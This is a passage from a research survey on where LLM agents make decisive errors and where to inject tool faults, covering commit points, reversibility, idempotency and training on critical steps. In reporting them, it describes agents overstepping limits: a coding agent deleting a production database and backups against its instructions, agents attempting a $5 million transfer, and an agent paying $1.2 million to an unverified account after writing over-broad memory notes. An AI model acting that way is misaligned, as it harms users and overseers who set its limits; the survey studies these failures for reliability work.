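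Two annotators who independently labelled the same LongRCA run chose the same step only 40.3 percent of the time, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1 percent of cases. The 31.5 percent in the table is therefore closer to human performance than it looks. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such human labels as costly and often ambiguous.

Agreement was much higher on τ²-bench, at 91.2 percent. Those runs were shorter, but the annotators had also seen suggestions from three models, which may have influenced their labels. The LongRCA annotators had seen only factual summaries. On the coding runs, GPT-5.4's suggestions matched the final labels 55.8 percent of the time, but its answers in the later test matched only 10.5 percent of the time. When making the suggestions, the model had also received the task's full specification and details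 of the failing tests, which probably explains part of the difference. A developer usually has this information and should give it to any model that reads failed runs.

### Candidates for a fault

Lists of places to inject faults tend to start with actions that change something. The annotated failures suggest adding the earlier results that the agent bases its assumptions on. In the `cd` case, the useful place for a fault would be the empty output at step 2, long before the agent tried to save its work. In the refund task, it would be the search that shows either one order or two.

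Replay gives some support to this. Shen and colleagues measured how coding agents' chance of success changed during a run, and found that the largest drop came a median of 28 percent of the way through. In 35 of 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first code edit. The drop occurred at a read in 81 percent of cases, but reads made up 75 percent of all steps, so knowing that a step is a read does little by itself to identify it as decisive.

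Position alone is also a weak guide to the decisive step. If half of the decisive errors fall in the first 7 steps, a step chosen at random from those 7 will be the one marked as decisive in about 7 percent of runs, compared with about 4 percent for a step chosen at random from a whole 27-step run. Choosing an early step might not help at all in customer service, where the critical errors come later.

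It is more useful to ask which assumption a failed run depended on and which tool result the agent took it from. Sometimes no such result exists. In the τ²-bench runs, 52.4 percent of the critical errors broke an instruction or policy the agent was given at the start, as in the airline case. Another 46.3 percent contradicted something earlier in the run, such as a tool result. These are closer to what a tool fault could cause.

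### Natural errors and injected faults

All of these labels are judgements made in hindsight. The annotators didn't correct the marked step and rerun the agent, so they couldn't confirm that the step decided the outcome. Shen and colleagues did check steps marked by four OpenAI models. At 64 of 95 marked steps, the agent's measured chance of success was no lower after the step than before it. The same was true of 5 of the 10 steps they checked that a human annotator had marked. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in the chance of success.

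These figures don't prove that most labels are wrong. With as few as 16 continuations on each side, a small drop is easy to miss, and in simulated repeats the full procedure found the exact step only 28 percent of the time. A real mistake also causes little drop if the agent makes it nearly every time. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Shen and colleagues count these as false alarms, but some may have been real mistakes that the agent recovered from, which are common.

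Annotators can only mark errors that agents actually make, so the step they mark most often can be a worse place for a fault than one they rarely mark. Suppose the refund agent picks the right order 99 percent of the time, and a wrong choice lowers its chance of success by 0.80. At another step it goes wrong 40 percent of the time, and each error lowers that chance by only 0.20. The second step causes ten times as many natural failures (0.08 per run, compared with 0.008), but a fault there can lower the chance of success by at most another 0.12. The strong fault described earlier would lower it by 0.63 at the choice of order.

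The agents are also out of date, and agents that solve most tasks may fail at different steps than these did. The runs in *Failure as a Process* date from May 2025 onwards, and the 21 combinations of model and scaffold passed between 19 and 45 percent of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a later version of the benchmark, Rahman and colleagues report a pass rate of 81.8 percent for the agent runs they used.

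*Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures so that the faulty step doesn't have to be identified in hindsight. It replays the start of a successful run exactly, injects an error, and records the step where it did so. *ReCast* (2026), which uses 6,257 of the resulting 12,326 failed runs, reports that the set includes only injections that turned success into failure. A single such change is still weak evidence that the error was decisive, because the agent might have failed without it. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) also injects errors by instructing the agent to make a particular kind of mistake at randomly chosen steps.

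Both sets contain mistakes by agents, not faults in their tools. The runs that *Who&When Pro* discarded would be as valuable for placing faults as the ones it kept, because together they would show how often an injection at each kind of step causes failure, and so which steps are fragile.

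## Writes, payments and deletions as places for faults

A developer can find the commit points, where a tool call makes a lasting change, just by reading the list of tools, whereas most of the measures so far need many runs, a map of the task or a model's internal probabilities. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, sorted the 541 tools in 42 simulated environments this way: 246 look something up, 119 check something and 176 change something. In a typical environment with 12 tools, that leaves about four to examine.

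A mistake at one of these four steps can lose money or data, but that doesn't mean a fault there is likely to change the outcome.

### Commits, repeats and compensation

The term "commit" comes from databases, where it is the moment a group of changes becomes permanent. Until then, the database can discard them all. A bank transfer takes money from one account and adds it to another, and the commit ensures that both changes happen or neither does. Agents rarely have this protection, because their tools belong to different systems. If a refund agent pays through a card company, updates the shop's records and emails the customer, it commits three times, and nothing can cancel all three at once.

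An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but paying out $80 is not. A payment service can make payment requests safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of paying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes that designers of language-model agents have not systematically adopted such methods.

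A compensating action, such as cancelling a booked ticket for a fee, makes up for a change that nobody can undo exactly. It leaves the system in an acceptable state rather than the original one. The idea comes from a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem on sagas, which are long operations divided into smaller ones that are committed separately. Each smaller operation has a compensating action in case a later one fails.

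### Classes of reversibility

Zhai and colleagues sort agents' actions into four classes. Idempotent actions only read, so there is nothing to undo (the term usually has a broader meaning in databases). Reversible actions have an exact inverse, such as creating and deleting a file. Compensable actions have only an approximate remedy, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email. Irreversible actions, such as settling a payment or deleting data with no backup, have no remedy or only a prohibitively expensive one.

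Zhai and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that the classes matter. A simulated user changed the request partway through a task, and a model graded the result from 1 to 5. Their method for adapting to the change scored 3.70 when every tool was read-only or reversible, and 2.92 when only a quarter of the tools were. But the score of an agent that knew the final request from the start also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, so much of the drop had other causes.

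Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the classes with a score from 0 to 1. A person who knows the tools assigns each one that makes changes to one of five tiers:

- another tool exactly undoes it
- it can be undone while some condition holds
- another tool partly compensates for it
- it permanently uses something up, such as a single-use certificate
- it has an effect outside the system, such as an email

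The last two tiers score 0. The first two score $w$, the person's confidence in the classification, although the second drops to 0 if its condition no longer holds. A compensable action scores

$$\phi = w\,(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$$

where $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the share of value that compensation can't restore. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the score is 0.855. A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step. POLAR blocks a call if the score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a way to undo the call.

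One reasonable way to classify the refund agent's calls is as follows:

| Call | Class in *Revisable by Design* | Tier in POLAR | POLAR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the policy or search for orders | Idempotent | none, because it only reads | none |
| Add an internal tag to the order | Reversible | exact inverse | up to 1 |
| Change the address on an unshipped order | Reversible | reversible under a condition | up to 1, then 0 after shipping |
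| Refund as store credit the shop can cancel | Compensable | partial compensation | between 0 and 1 |
| Refund to the customer's card | Irreversible once settled | outside effect | 0 |
| Email the customer | Compensable | outside effect | 0 |

The two schemes disagree about the email. Zhai and colleagues consider a correction an adequate remedy, while Kang and colleagues treat anything that leaves the system as final. The first view seems more sensible for a routine confirmation, but the second is safer if the email contains someone else's address.

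### Why a tool's name is not enough

Both kinds of refund in the table could come from a single tool called `issue_refund`, with the payment method as an argument. The amount matters too, because a shop may write off a mistaken refund of $5 but try to recover one of $5,000. The class also depends on timing. The agent can correct an address before the parcel ships, and a card company may be able to stop a payment before it settles.

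Whether an action can be undone can depend more on the recipient than on the action itself. An agent can easily delete a paragraph from an internal note but can't recall the same paragraph from a customer's inbox. Even an action that seems to reverse another may not restore everything. Kang and colleagues note that an airline's system gives a rebooked customer a new reservation number, so booking again doesn't exactly undo a cancellation.

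The tool list is least informative for coding agents. Many have a single tool that runs any command, so the same tool can list the files in a folder or erase a disk. The developer then has to classify each call by its arguments and the current state of the system.

### Four places around one refund

Suppose the agent finds an order for $80 headphones, checks that nobody has refunded it yet, issues the refund, and looks at the order again before emailing the customer. A fault could go in any of four places.

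A fault in the record the agent reads first might change the order number or hide a second order. This tests whether the agent confirms what it is about to refund. The payment works normally, so nothing at the commit point looks wrong.

A fault between the check and the payment makes information that was correct at the check out of date. In the refund task, a colleague might refund the order while the agent waits for the customer to say "yes". Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) attributes the problem in browser agents to the lack of any way to check and act in a single step. The page can change during the seconds the model takes to choose its next action.

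Developers can also find these places from the tool list. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a method in which GPT-4o judges, from the tool descriptions alone, whether the first tool in each ordered pair could check something that the second relies on. A shop with 15 tools has 210 ordered pairs. Combined with two other defences, the method reduced the share of runs with this flaw from 12 to 8 percent on 66 tasks, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). In the refund task, a well-built payment tool would refuse to refund the same order twice, so the fault would test the tool more than the agent.

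In the reply to the payment, the most revealing fault is a timeout. The agent can't tell whether the money moved before the connection failed, and the right response depends on it:

| When the timeout occurs | Retry at once | Never retry | Check first, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the money moves | paid once | never paid | paid once |
| After the money moves | paid twice | paid once | paid once |

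*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes two runs of a task in which an agent had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment went through but returned an error. In one run, the agent checked the list of payments and moved on to the other seven coworkers. In the other, it paid the first coworker again, which emptied the account, so the last payment came from the user's card.

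The task's grader missed the duplicate because it checked only who had received money and that each payment was $200. A developer who relied on that grader would have measured no effect from the fault, even though the user lost $200. A developer testing faults in the replies to payments has to count the payments.

Checking before a retry doesn't always prevent a duplicate. In one run in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a post and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, found nothing and published again. The first request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds after the start, so the post appeared twice. Only an idempotency key or a long enough wait would have prevented this.

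Agents don't always use such keys correctly. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave agents a valid key and an unrelated one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the unrelated key was described as an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. For Luna at least, the wording around a timeout may affect the agent's decision as much as the timeout itself does.

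A fault in the later confirmation might make the order page still show "not refunded" after a successful payment. It can't affect the first refund, but it can lead the agent to issue a second one or give the customer false information. If a developer puts false information in both the reply and the confirmation, the agent may have no way to discover the truth. In He and colleagues' SSCBench, agents relied on a false report of success in 47 of 56 cases when the stored record contradicted it, and in all 56 when the record agreed with it. Failing a test in which the record agrees with the false report is not evidence that the agent is careless.

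### Evidence before the first use

He and colleagues describe more precisely when a false fact starts to do damage. This is the first dependent use, meaning the first message, tool call or handoff after the fault whose content depends on the affected fact. In the refund task, this may come before the payment. If the agent tells the customer that it will refund order 4471, that message already depends on the false order number.

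Evidence against the fact can arrive before this first use, after it or never. He and colleagues accepted a case only if they could show a legitimate route by which an agent could find the evidence in time. They built 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults, in τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Five models took part, each only on tasks it had first solved without a fault, for a total of 1,191 runs. The main results count one run per model and case:

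| Fault | Evidence before first use | After | Never | Runs that relied on the false fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight dated too early | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong payment type | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
| Wrong option on an ordered item | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58 |
| Success reported for a change that never happened | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

The last column has fewer runs for the wrong option because it leaves out control cases and unclear ones.

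The first row shows that an agent can rely on a false value even when the evidence against it is in view. Every run relied on the false return date, although it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same record.

The timing mattered more for the false report of success. Agents relied on the report in 17 of the 57 runs where evidence arrived in time, and in all 84 of the others. Agents that look for evidence may also be more careful in other ways, so He and colleagues tested whether the evidence itself prevented the error by removing a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation. Evidence then arrived in time in none of 115 runs, compared with 54 before, and reliance on the false report rose from 76 runs to all 115.

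Models also differed widely in whether they looked for contrary evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro saw no contrary evidence in any of its 30. The same fault in the same place therefore tests how one model handles a contradiction and whether another looks for one at all. A developer can't interpret the result without recording when the model saw the contrary evidence.

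An agent may change course too late to prevent an error. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence against the false success came late, the agent had stopped endorsing it by the end, but it had already misinformed the customer. If the agent had sent a payment instead of a message, the wrong person would still have the money after the agent changed its mind.

### Agents just before a lasting change

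The AgentAbstain tests suggest that agents aren't especially careful before commit points, where such care would reduce the harm from a fault. Liu, Zhang and colleagues wrote 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or conflicting evidence. An agent should carry out one task in each pair and stop or ask a question in the other. On average, 17 models did the right thing in 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1 percent of those where they should have stopped or asked.

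The models correctly held back in 58.5 percent of tasks that would change something and 61.8 percent of tasks that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them. When the warning appeared during the run, 74 percent of failures happened after the agent had seen it in a tool result. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so current agents may do better.

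Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested newer models on a problem close to the refund example. A user asks for an irreversible action, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's reservation, and two records match. Zhao and colleagues varied only what the search returned, and measured how often the agent acted without asking:

| Result of the search | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
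|---|---|---|
| One record (only one exists) | 80% | 96–100% |
| First of two records, with no warning | 79% | 93–100% |
| First record, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| First record, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newer models are careful when something signals a second record, but no agent can respond to a record it has no sign of. If the user is equally likely to mean either reservation, about half of the actions in the second row affect the wrong one. Silently shortening a list is therefore a strong fault even for the best agents, though adding a count makes it weak. The fault is also realistic, because in a sample of tools that limit the number of results, about two in five gave no sign that more existed.

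Agents can be less likely to take an unsafe action when the user states the false assumption behind the request. In a second set of tasks, the user asks for an action such as deleting a folder, and a count in the search result shows that the folder isn't empty. The 27 agents that usually acted when it was safe went ahead in 67 percent of these runs. When the user also wrongly said that the folder was empty, they went ahead in 28 percent.

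Making an action reversible didn't make these agents safer. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a restore tool and told them the action could be undone, the agents that had been holding back acted more often. Of the 12 agents that acted when the search gave a count of two, 11 mentioned the doubt to the user in at most half of those runs, which matters because a restore tool helps only if someone knows there is something to undo.

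The cause of a bad payment can even lie in an earlier session. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, for users who asked them not to keep checking with them. The agents wrote notes for future sessions, and 93 percent of the 599 notes examined were broader than what the user said. In one later session, an agent with such a note sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

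When they had no notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1 percent of high-stakes simulations. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81 percent and Opus in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of task. Some of these tasks required only a check that the agent could have run itself. A developer who looks only within a single trajectory for places to put faults would miss the note.

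### How one company lost its database

In April 2026, a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, deleted the production database and all backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that an agent working in a test environment ran into an ordinary error, mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for one.

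PocketOS's chief executive, Jeremy Crane, blamed the systems around the agent more than the agent itself. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, a single call could erase a volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, and the agent's access token also worked outside the test environment. With a separate backup, the data could have been recovered after the same call, which is another reason not to classify an action by its name.

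The case also shows a gap in the method. A developer who listed only the writes that the task required would have missed the deletion, so the list has to cover everything that the agent's credentials allow. A useful test would put a credential error at the earlier step, in a sandbox where the agent has a token with too much access, and see what the agent does next.

### What a list of commit points misses

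Reads are not commit points, but some are decisive. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 of τ-bench's retail tasks. The shop's lookup tool returns only the first match. When the wrong customer came first, 13 agents completed 10.2 percent of the tasks, compared with 64.7 percent when only one customer matched.

That is a fault effect of about 0.55, at a step that doesn't change the database. The agents wrote to the wrong account in 23.2 percent of conversations, so a developer who counted only bad writes would have missed more than half of the damage. Wrong assumptions are similar, because coding agents in the annotated runs often made their decisive error well before any lasting change. A list of writes also can't include a write that an agent should make but doesn't.

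Many writes involve no real decision. Once the customer has confirmed the order and the amount, issuing the refund is routine. Kang and colleagues report results for POLAR, a system that treats every such call as dangerous. In retail tasks, it most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered items, which customers may well have asked for. With POLAR, the average score of the model gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

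POLAR helped four of six models in airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18, but its detailed classification may not have been the reason. In a separate test with one model, the full system gained 0.080, while a version that blocked nearly every write gained 0.087. This test measured task scores, not the harm prevented, so it doesn't test the classes directly. But it gives little reason to think that a finer scale of reversibility is better for finding the calls where an agent goes wrong.

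The best reply to these objections is that commit points measure severity, or how much a mistake would cost. Criticality is about whether the choice of action changes the result, and a pass-or-fail score treats all failures as equally bad. The two are easy to combine:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{fault effect} \times \text{average loss per extra failure}$$

The table applies this to four faults in the refund task. The losses are illustrative, and the fault effects of 0.28 and 0.80 come from earlier examples.

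| Fault | Fault effect | Loss per failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading search result, refund to a card | 0.28 | $80 | $22.40 |
| Misleading search result, store credit the shop can cancel | 0.28 | $5 | $1.40 |
| Order service down, so a human takes over | 0.80 | $5 | $4.00 |
| Wrong value in a field of the payment reply that the agent ignores | 0 | $80 | $0 |

The outage ranks first by fault effect alone, although it takes up only a few minutes of staff time. The harmless error in the payment reply ties for first by severity alone. Multiplying effect by severity puts the misleading search that precedes a card refund at the top, which is probably where most shops would want to test.

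*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that an organisation's policy, rather than the model's reading of a request, should decide which tools count as high-impact. The same policy could supply the loss figures. These can be rough, because the costs of a wrong payment and a handover often differ by a factor of ten or more. Developers still have to run the agent to measure a fault's effect, but the list of commit points narrows down where to begin. For a refund call with an order number, an amount and a payment method, the developer can start by placing faults in the few tool results that supplied those three values.

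## Training on chosen steps compared with random steps

Another way to judge a measure of criticality is to train an agent mainly on the steps the measure selects and see how much the agent improves. The natural comparison is the same amount of training on random steps. Without it, an improvement may come from the extra training, or from a stronger model that supplied better actions, rather than from the choice of steps. Few trials include this comparison.

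### Restarting games from critical states

Game-playing programs often stop improving during training before they play well. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tries to get them past this point by starting some training games in the middle. The program plays a game, and a mask network like StateMask's picks the state that mattered most. The next training game starts from that state with probability $p$, and from the usual beginning otherwise. The program also gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which encourages it to try new things. The control works the same way, but picks one of the visited states at random.

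| Task | Reward before | After, random states | After, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d (robot) | 3,769 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher (robot) | −5.79 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Altering malware to evade a detector | 42.2 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

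Training on critical states improved performance more than training on random states in all eight tasks. For the four simulated robots, the choice hardly mattered, since random states produced 86 to 94 percent of the improvement that critical states did. In the other four tasks, random states produced at most 42 percent of it, and in network defence they made the program worse. The malware result is less certain because the scores varied by about 8 points between runs. Random states may have worked better for the robots because a walking robot faces much the same problem at every step, whereas the outcome of a task like driving depends on a few moments.

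Training worked best when the probability $p$ of starting a game from a critical state was 0.25 or 0.5, and worked badly when all or none of the games started from one. An older method that starts only from critical states, and has no bonus for exploring, lowered the driving score from 10.3 to 7.6. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the program adapts too closely to the few situations it practises.

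They also point out that practising a critical state achieves little if the program already takes the best action there. A fault at such a state can still do great harm, so a list of the steps most worth practising may be a poor guide to where to place faults.

### Four trials with language-model agents

Four training methods from 2026 select steps in different ways. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues) looks for steps where a different action would have made a failed run succeed. *CRISP* (Mo, Yan and colleagues) keeps the steps that supplied evidence for the final answer. *AREX* (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence) uses fixed rules to detect discoveries and changes of direction in web research. In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues), the agent reads its own attempt and names the turn where it first went wrong.

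| Method | Compared with | Result | Random-step control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Step Optimization | the same model before this training | 49.5% against 35.9% on GAIA, 29 against 23 on XBench | no |
| CRISP | training on the final answer alone | 15.1% and 33.2% fewer turns at similar accuracy | no |
| AREX | the same training on random steps | 82.5% against 74.1% on BrowseComp | yes |
| R3L | the same method, with updates to the whole run | 0.928 against 0.914 on ALFWorld | not in the main ablation |

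GAIA, XBench and BrowseComp consist of questions that require research on the web. Only AREX had the control that matters most here.

### Steps where another action succeeded

Critical Step Optimization starts from the failed runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions and scores them, along with the original, from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the original action scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65. The small agent then continues from each high-scoring alternative on its own. If it succeeds, the method trains the agent to prefer that alternative to its original action. Li and colleagues trained on only 16 percent of the steps and report relative gains of 37 percent on GAIA and 26 percent on XBench.

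An agent trained on scores for every step, using the same judge, reached 38.9 percent on GAIA, well below the 49.5 percent for selected steps. But besides selecting steps, the selective version also checks that the alternative leads to success. Removing that check lowered its result to 43.6 percent. Removing only the judge's filter lowered it to 48.5 percent, a difference of about one question out of 103. The filter therefore reduced the training pairs needed from 1,967 to 671 but did little to improve the agent.

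Some of the gain came from the stronger model. When Li and colleagues kept the same steps but took both the good and the bad actions from the small agent, the GAIA score rose to 42.7 percent, half of the full gain. To isolate the effect of choosing steps, they would have needed to train on the stronger model's actions at an equal number of random steps.

A single successful continuation is also weak evidence that a step was critical. In the failed shop runs that Canale and Soulis replayed, the agent succeeded 27.7 percent of the time after repeating its original action. If five alternative actions each had that same success rate, at least one would succeed 80 percent of the time, even though none was better than the original. With a success rate of 5 percent, at least one would still succeed 23 percent of the time. A developer who wants to reuse such steps to place faults should first compare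 the alternative with new continuations of the original action.

### Steps that supplied the evidence

CRISP tries to make search agents faster, not more accurate. A large model reads a finished run backwards from the answer and marks each step that provided evidence for it, or that led to a later step that did. A smaller model learns to do the same in one pass. During training, a correct run earns a small bonus in addition to the reward for the right answer:

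$$\text{bonus} = 0.1 \times \frac{K}{K + 0.7\,T}$$

Here $K$ is the number of marked steps and $T$ is the number of other steps that used a tool. A run with two marked steps and one other tool step earns a bonus of 0.074. A wrong answer earns no bonus, however short the run.

The average BrowseComp run fell from 31.0 to 26.3 turns, and accuracy fell from 36.2 to 35.7 percent. A method that penalises every tool call shortened runs further, to 21.2 turns, but accuracy dropped to 29.4 percent. This suggests that the marks protect some useful steps, though Mo and colleagues didn't test a version with random marks.

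In a more direct check, an agent received part or all of its earlier run and finished from there. It answered 33 of 100 questions correctly when given only the marked steps, 27 when given only the unmarked steps, and 35 when given the full run. The six-question difference between marked and unmarked steps could easily be noise.

This selector is appealing for placing faults because it identifies tool results that the answer depended on. But it leaves a step unmarked if a later step gives the same evidence more directly. Suppose the refund agent sees the order number in the customer's receipt and again in a search result. CRISP would mark only the search, yet corrupting the search result might do no harm, because the agent has already read the receipt. The list of marked steps also isn't very short. In correct runs by the agent trained without the bonus, the smaller model marked 34 percent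 of the tool steps on BrowseComp and 42 percent on a second benchmark.

### The trial with a random control

AREX detects three kinds of key step. One is the first tool call to find evidence relevant to the answer after several unsuccessful calls. Another is the point where the agent drops a wrong hypothesis and searches in a better direction. The third is an update to the agent's notes that preserves verified findings and plans what to do next. The detection rules use the known correct answer and apply only to runs that reached it.

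The model first trains on whole runs, then trains again on key steps selected from them. In the second stage, it sees everything before a key step but learns only from the step itself. As a control, *AREX* replaced the key steps with random ones from the same runs, keeping the amount of text and training the same. Accuracy on BrowseComp was 8.4 points lower with the random steps. BrowseComp has about 1,300 questions, so the gap is unlikely to come from chance in which questions were chosen, although repeating the training might give a somewhat different gap.

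The experiment shows that training on the chosen steps worked better than training on random ones, but not that it worked better because the chosen steps decided the outcome. After training on whole runs, the model's average loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct text a lower probability, was still 0.28 to 0.30 on the chosen steps, compared with 0.23 on ordinary steps. Training on any poorly learned steps might have helped as much. A control using steps selected only for their high loss would distinguish between the two explanations.

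In the ALFWorld replay experiment, low-confidence steps had no clear lead over random ones. The contrast with AREX may have several causes. The replay experiment changed one action per attempt, while AREX trained on many selected steps and had access to the right answers when selecting those steps.

### Decisive steps move as the agent learns

R3L restarts a failed or inefficient attempt from the turn that the agent identified as the source of the problem, called the pivot, and gives the agent written advice based on the agent's own diagnosis. It then removes the advice and trains only on the steps from the pivot onwards. Training on the whole run instead lowered average reward by 0.007 to 0.014 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in three simulated environments. The benefit of training only from the pivot was therefore small, and a random pivot might have provided some of it.

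The pivot moved during training, which is the more useful finding for placing faults. Its average position went from about turn 2 to beyond turn 6 in ALFWorld, and from about turn 2 to beyond turn 12 in ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science experiments. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent had learned to handle the early turns. In a simulated web shop, the average rose from turn 1 to turn 4 within 20 training updates, then fell back to about turn 1, so decisive steps don't always move later in the task.

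Part of the movement may reflect better diagnosis. On 100 failed ALFWorld runs, the larger agent's pivot was within one turn of a reference label 57 percent of the time after 100 updates and 76 percent after 400. Restarts from a correct pivot succeeded 85 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent from a wrong one, though failures that are easier to diagnose may also be easier to repair. Whatever causes the movement, a list of decisive steps that a developer makes before training can be out of date well before training ends.

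### The case for coverage

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, argue that singling out steps is often a mistake. Their subject is credit assignment, which means deciding how strongly each turn of an attempt should be reinforced or discouraged once the result is known. The usual method gives every turn the same credit $A$, based on how the attempt compares with others at the same task. The alternative divides $A$ among the turns:

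$$a_t = w_t A, \qquad \sum_t w_t = 1$$

In the targeted version, the weight $w_t$ is turn $t$'s share of the progress visible in the database. If only the final write changes the database, that turn gets all the credit. The shuffled version assigns the same weights to random turns, so the credit stays just as concentrated. Most other trials lack this random-step control.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench's retail tasks. For each of five random seeds, they collected one batch of attempts and used it for a single training update in each version, so all the versions learned from the same data. The scores below include partial credit and are from tasks held out of training.

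| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.522 |
| Pass or fail only | 0.484 |
| Partial credit, same for every turn | 0.563 |
| Partial credit, on turns that made visible progress | 0.510 |
| Partial credit, on random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 |

Concentrating training on targeted turns did no better than concentrating it on random turns, and both did worse than treating all turns alike. There were too few seeds to rule out a modest difference between targeted and random turns in either direction.

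Their explanation is that the credit covers too few of the necessary steps. Exchanging a purchased item requires a chain of 5 to 8 tool calls, such as finding the customer, opening the order and looking up the replacement. Only the final write changes the database, so in 98 percent of attempts all the visible progress fell on one turn. Yet in every successful attempt, the order and product numbers in the write came from earlier reads. Crediting only the write teaches the agent nothing about how to get those numbers, and crediting one random turn also leaves out most of the chain.

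They summarise this as the share of the chain that the checker can see:

$$V_d = \frac{k}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of necessary steps and $k$ is the number whose correctness the checker reveals. For the retail tasks $V_d$ is between 0.12 and 0.20. In a small artificial task where Zhou and colleagues could vary it, targeting overtook even credit only when $V_d$ reached about 0.8. They couldn't reproduce that crossover with a real model. Even when they supplied the correct labels for the reads, concentrated credit did no better than even credit.

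The pattern held on BFCL, a benchmark whose checker examines the system after every turn but detects only about 2 of the 5 or 6 necessary steps. Targeted credit lowered success by 3.6 points compared with even credit, and random credit lowered it by 3.4. The clearest test used a model from another family and kept the total credit fixed. Putting all the credit on one turn lowered success by 4.8 points compared with spreading it over all turns, and putting it on the turns the checker could detect lowered success by 1.7. Spreading it over all the tool calls caused no measurable drop.

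This is good evidence against rewarding only the turns where something visibly changed, but weaker evidence against choosing decisive steps by other means. The targeted turn was usually the final write, and earlier sections gave reasons to doubt that agents make their important choices at a write. Zhou and colleagues also tried crediting only the reads that the task required, along with several other selections, and found no reliable benefit, but that test used four seeds and separate training runs. Their main comparisons also cover one update rather than a full course of training.

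Their result can largely be reconciled with AREX, which had already trained on whole runs before it repeated the key steps, so the ordinary steps weren't neglected. In RICE, starting from critical states helped when the program also practised from the usual start. Extra training on chosen steps seems to work best when it is added to broad training, and badly when it replaces it.

When a developer corrupts the result at step 6, the agent still acts at the other steps and can learn from them. But if the fault is always at step 6, the agent gets no practice in dealing with faults elsewhere.

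### How fault injectors choose a position

In most current tools, a person, a fixed rule or chance determines where a fault occurs. In AgentCheck, the user selects the type of fault, the tool and which call to that tool should fail, for example a timeout on the first request for an incident report. Mazumder and Lia also supply 120 ready-made scenarios, but they set the fault's position as part of each scenario's design, without using a criticality measure. ReliabilityBench places faults at random, and Kraishan uses a fixed rule.

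Work on training with faults has focused more on making the faults realistic than on choosing where to place them. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) collected 177,700 tool results from agents on nine benchmarks and sorted the 24,510 errors among them into eight families. It injects these errors at random during training, and balances the families so that the agent also encounters the rare ones. *PALADIN* (2025) adds failures from seven classes to recorded runs and uses GPT-5 to write a suitable recovery from the point of failure. Neither paper describes a way to choose the steps where a fault would matter most.

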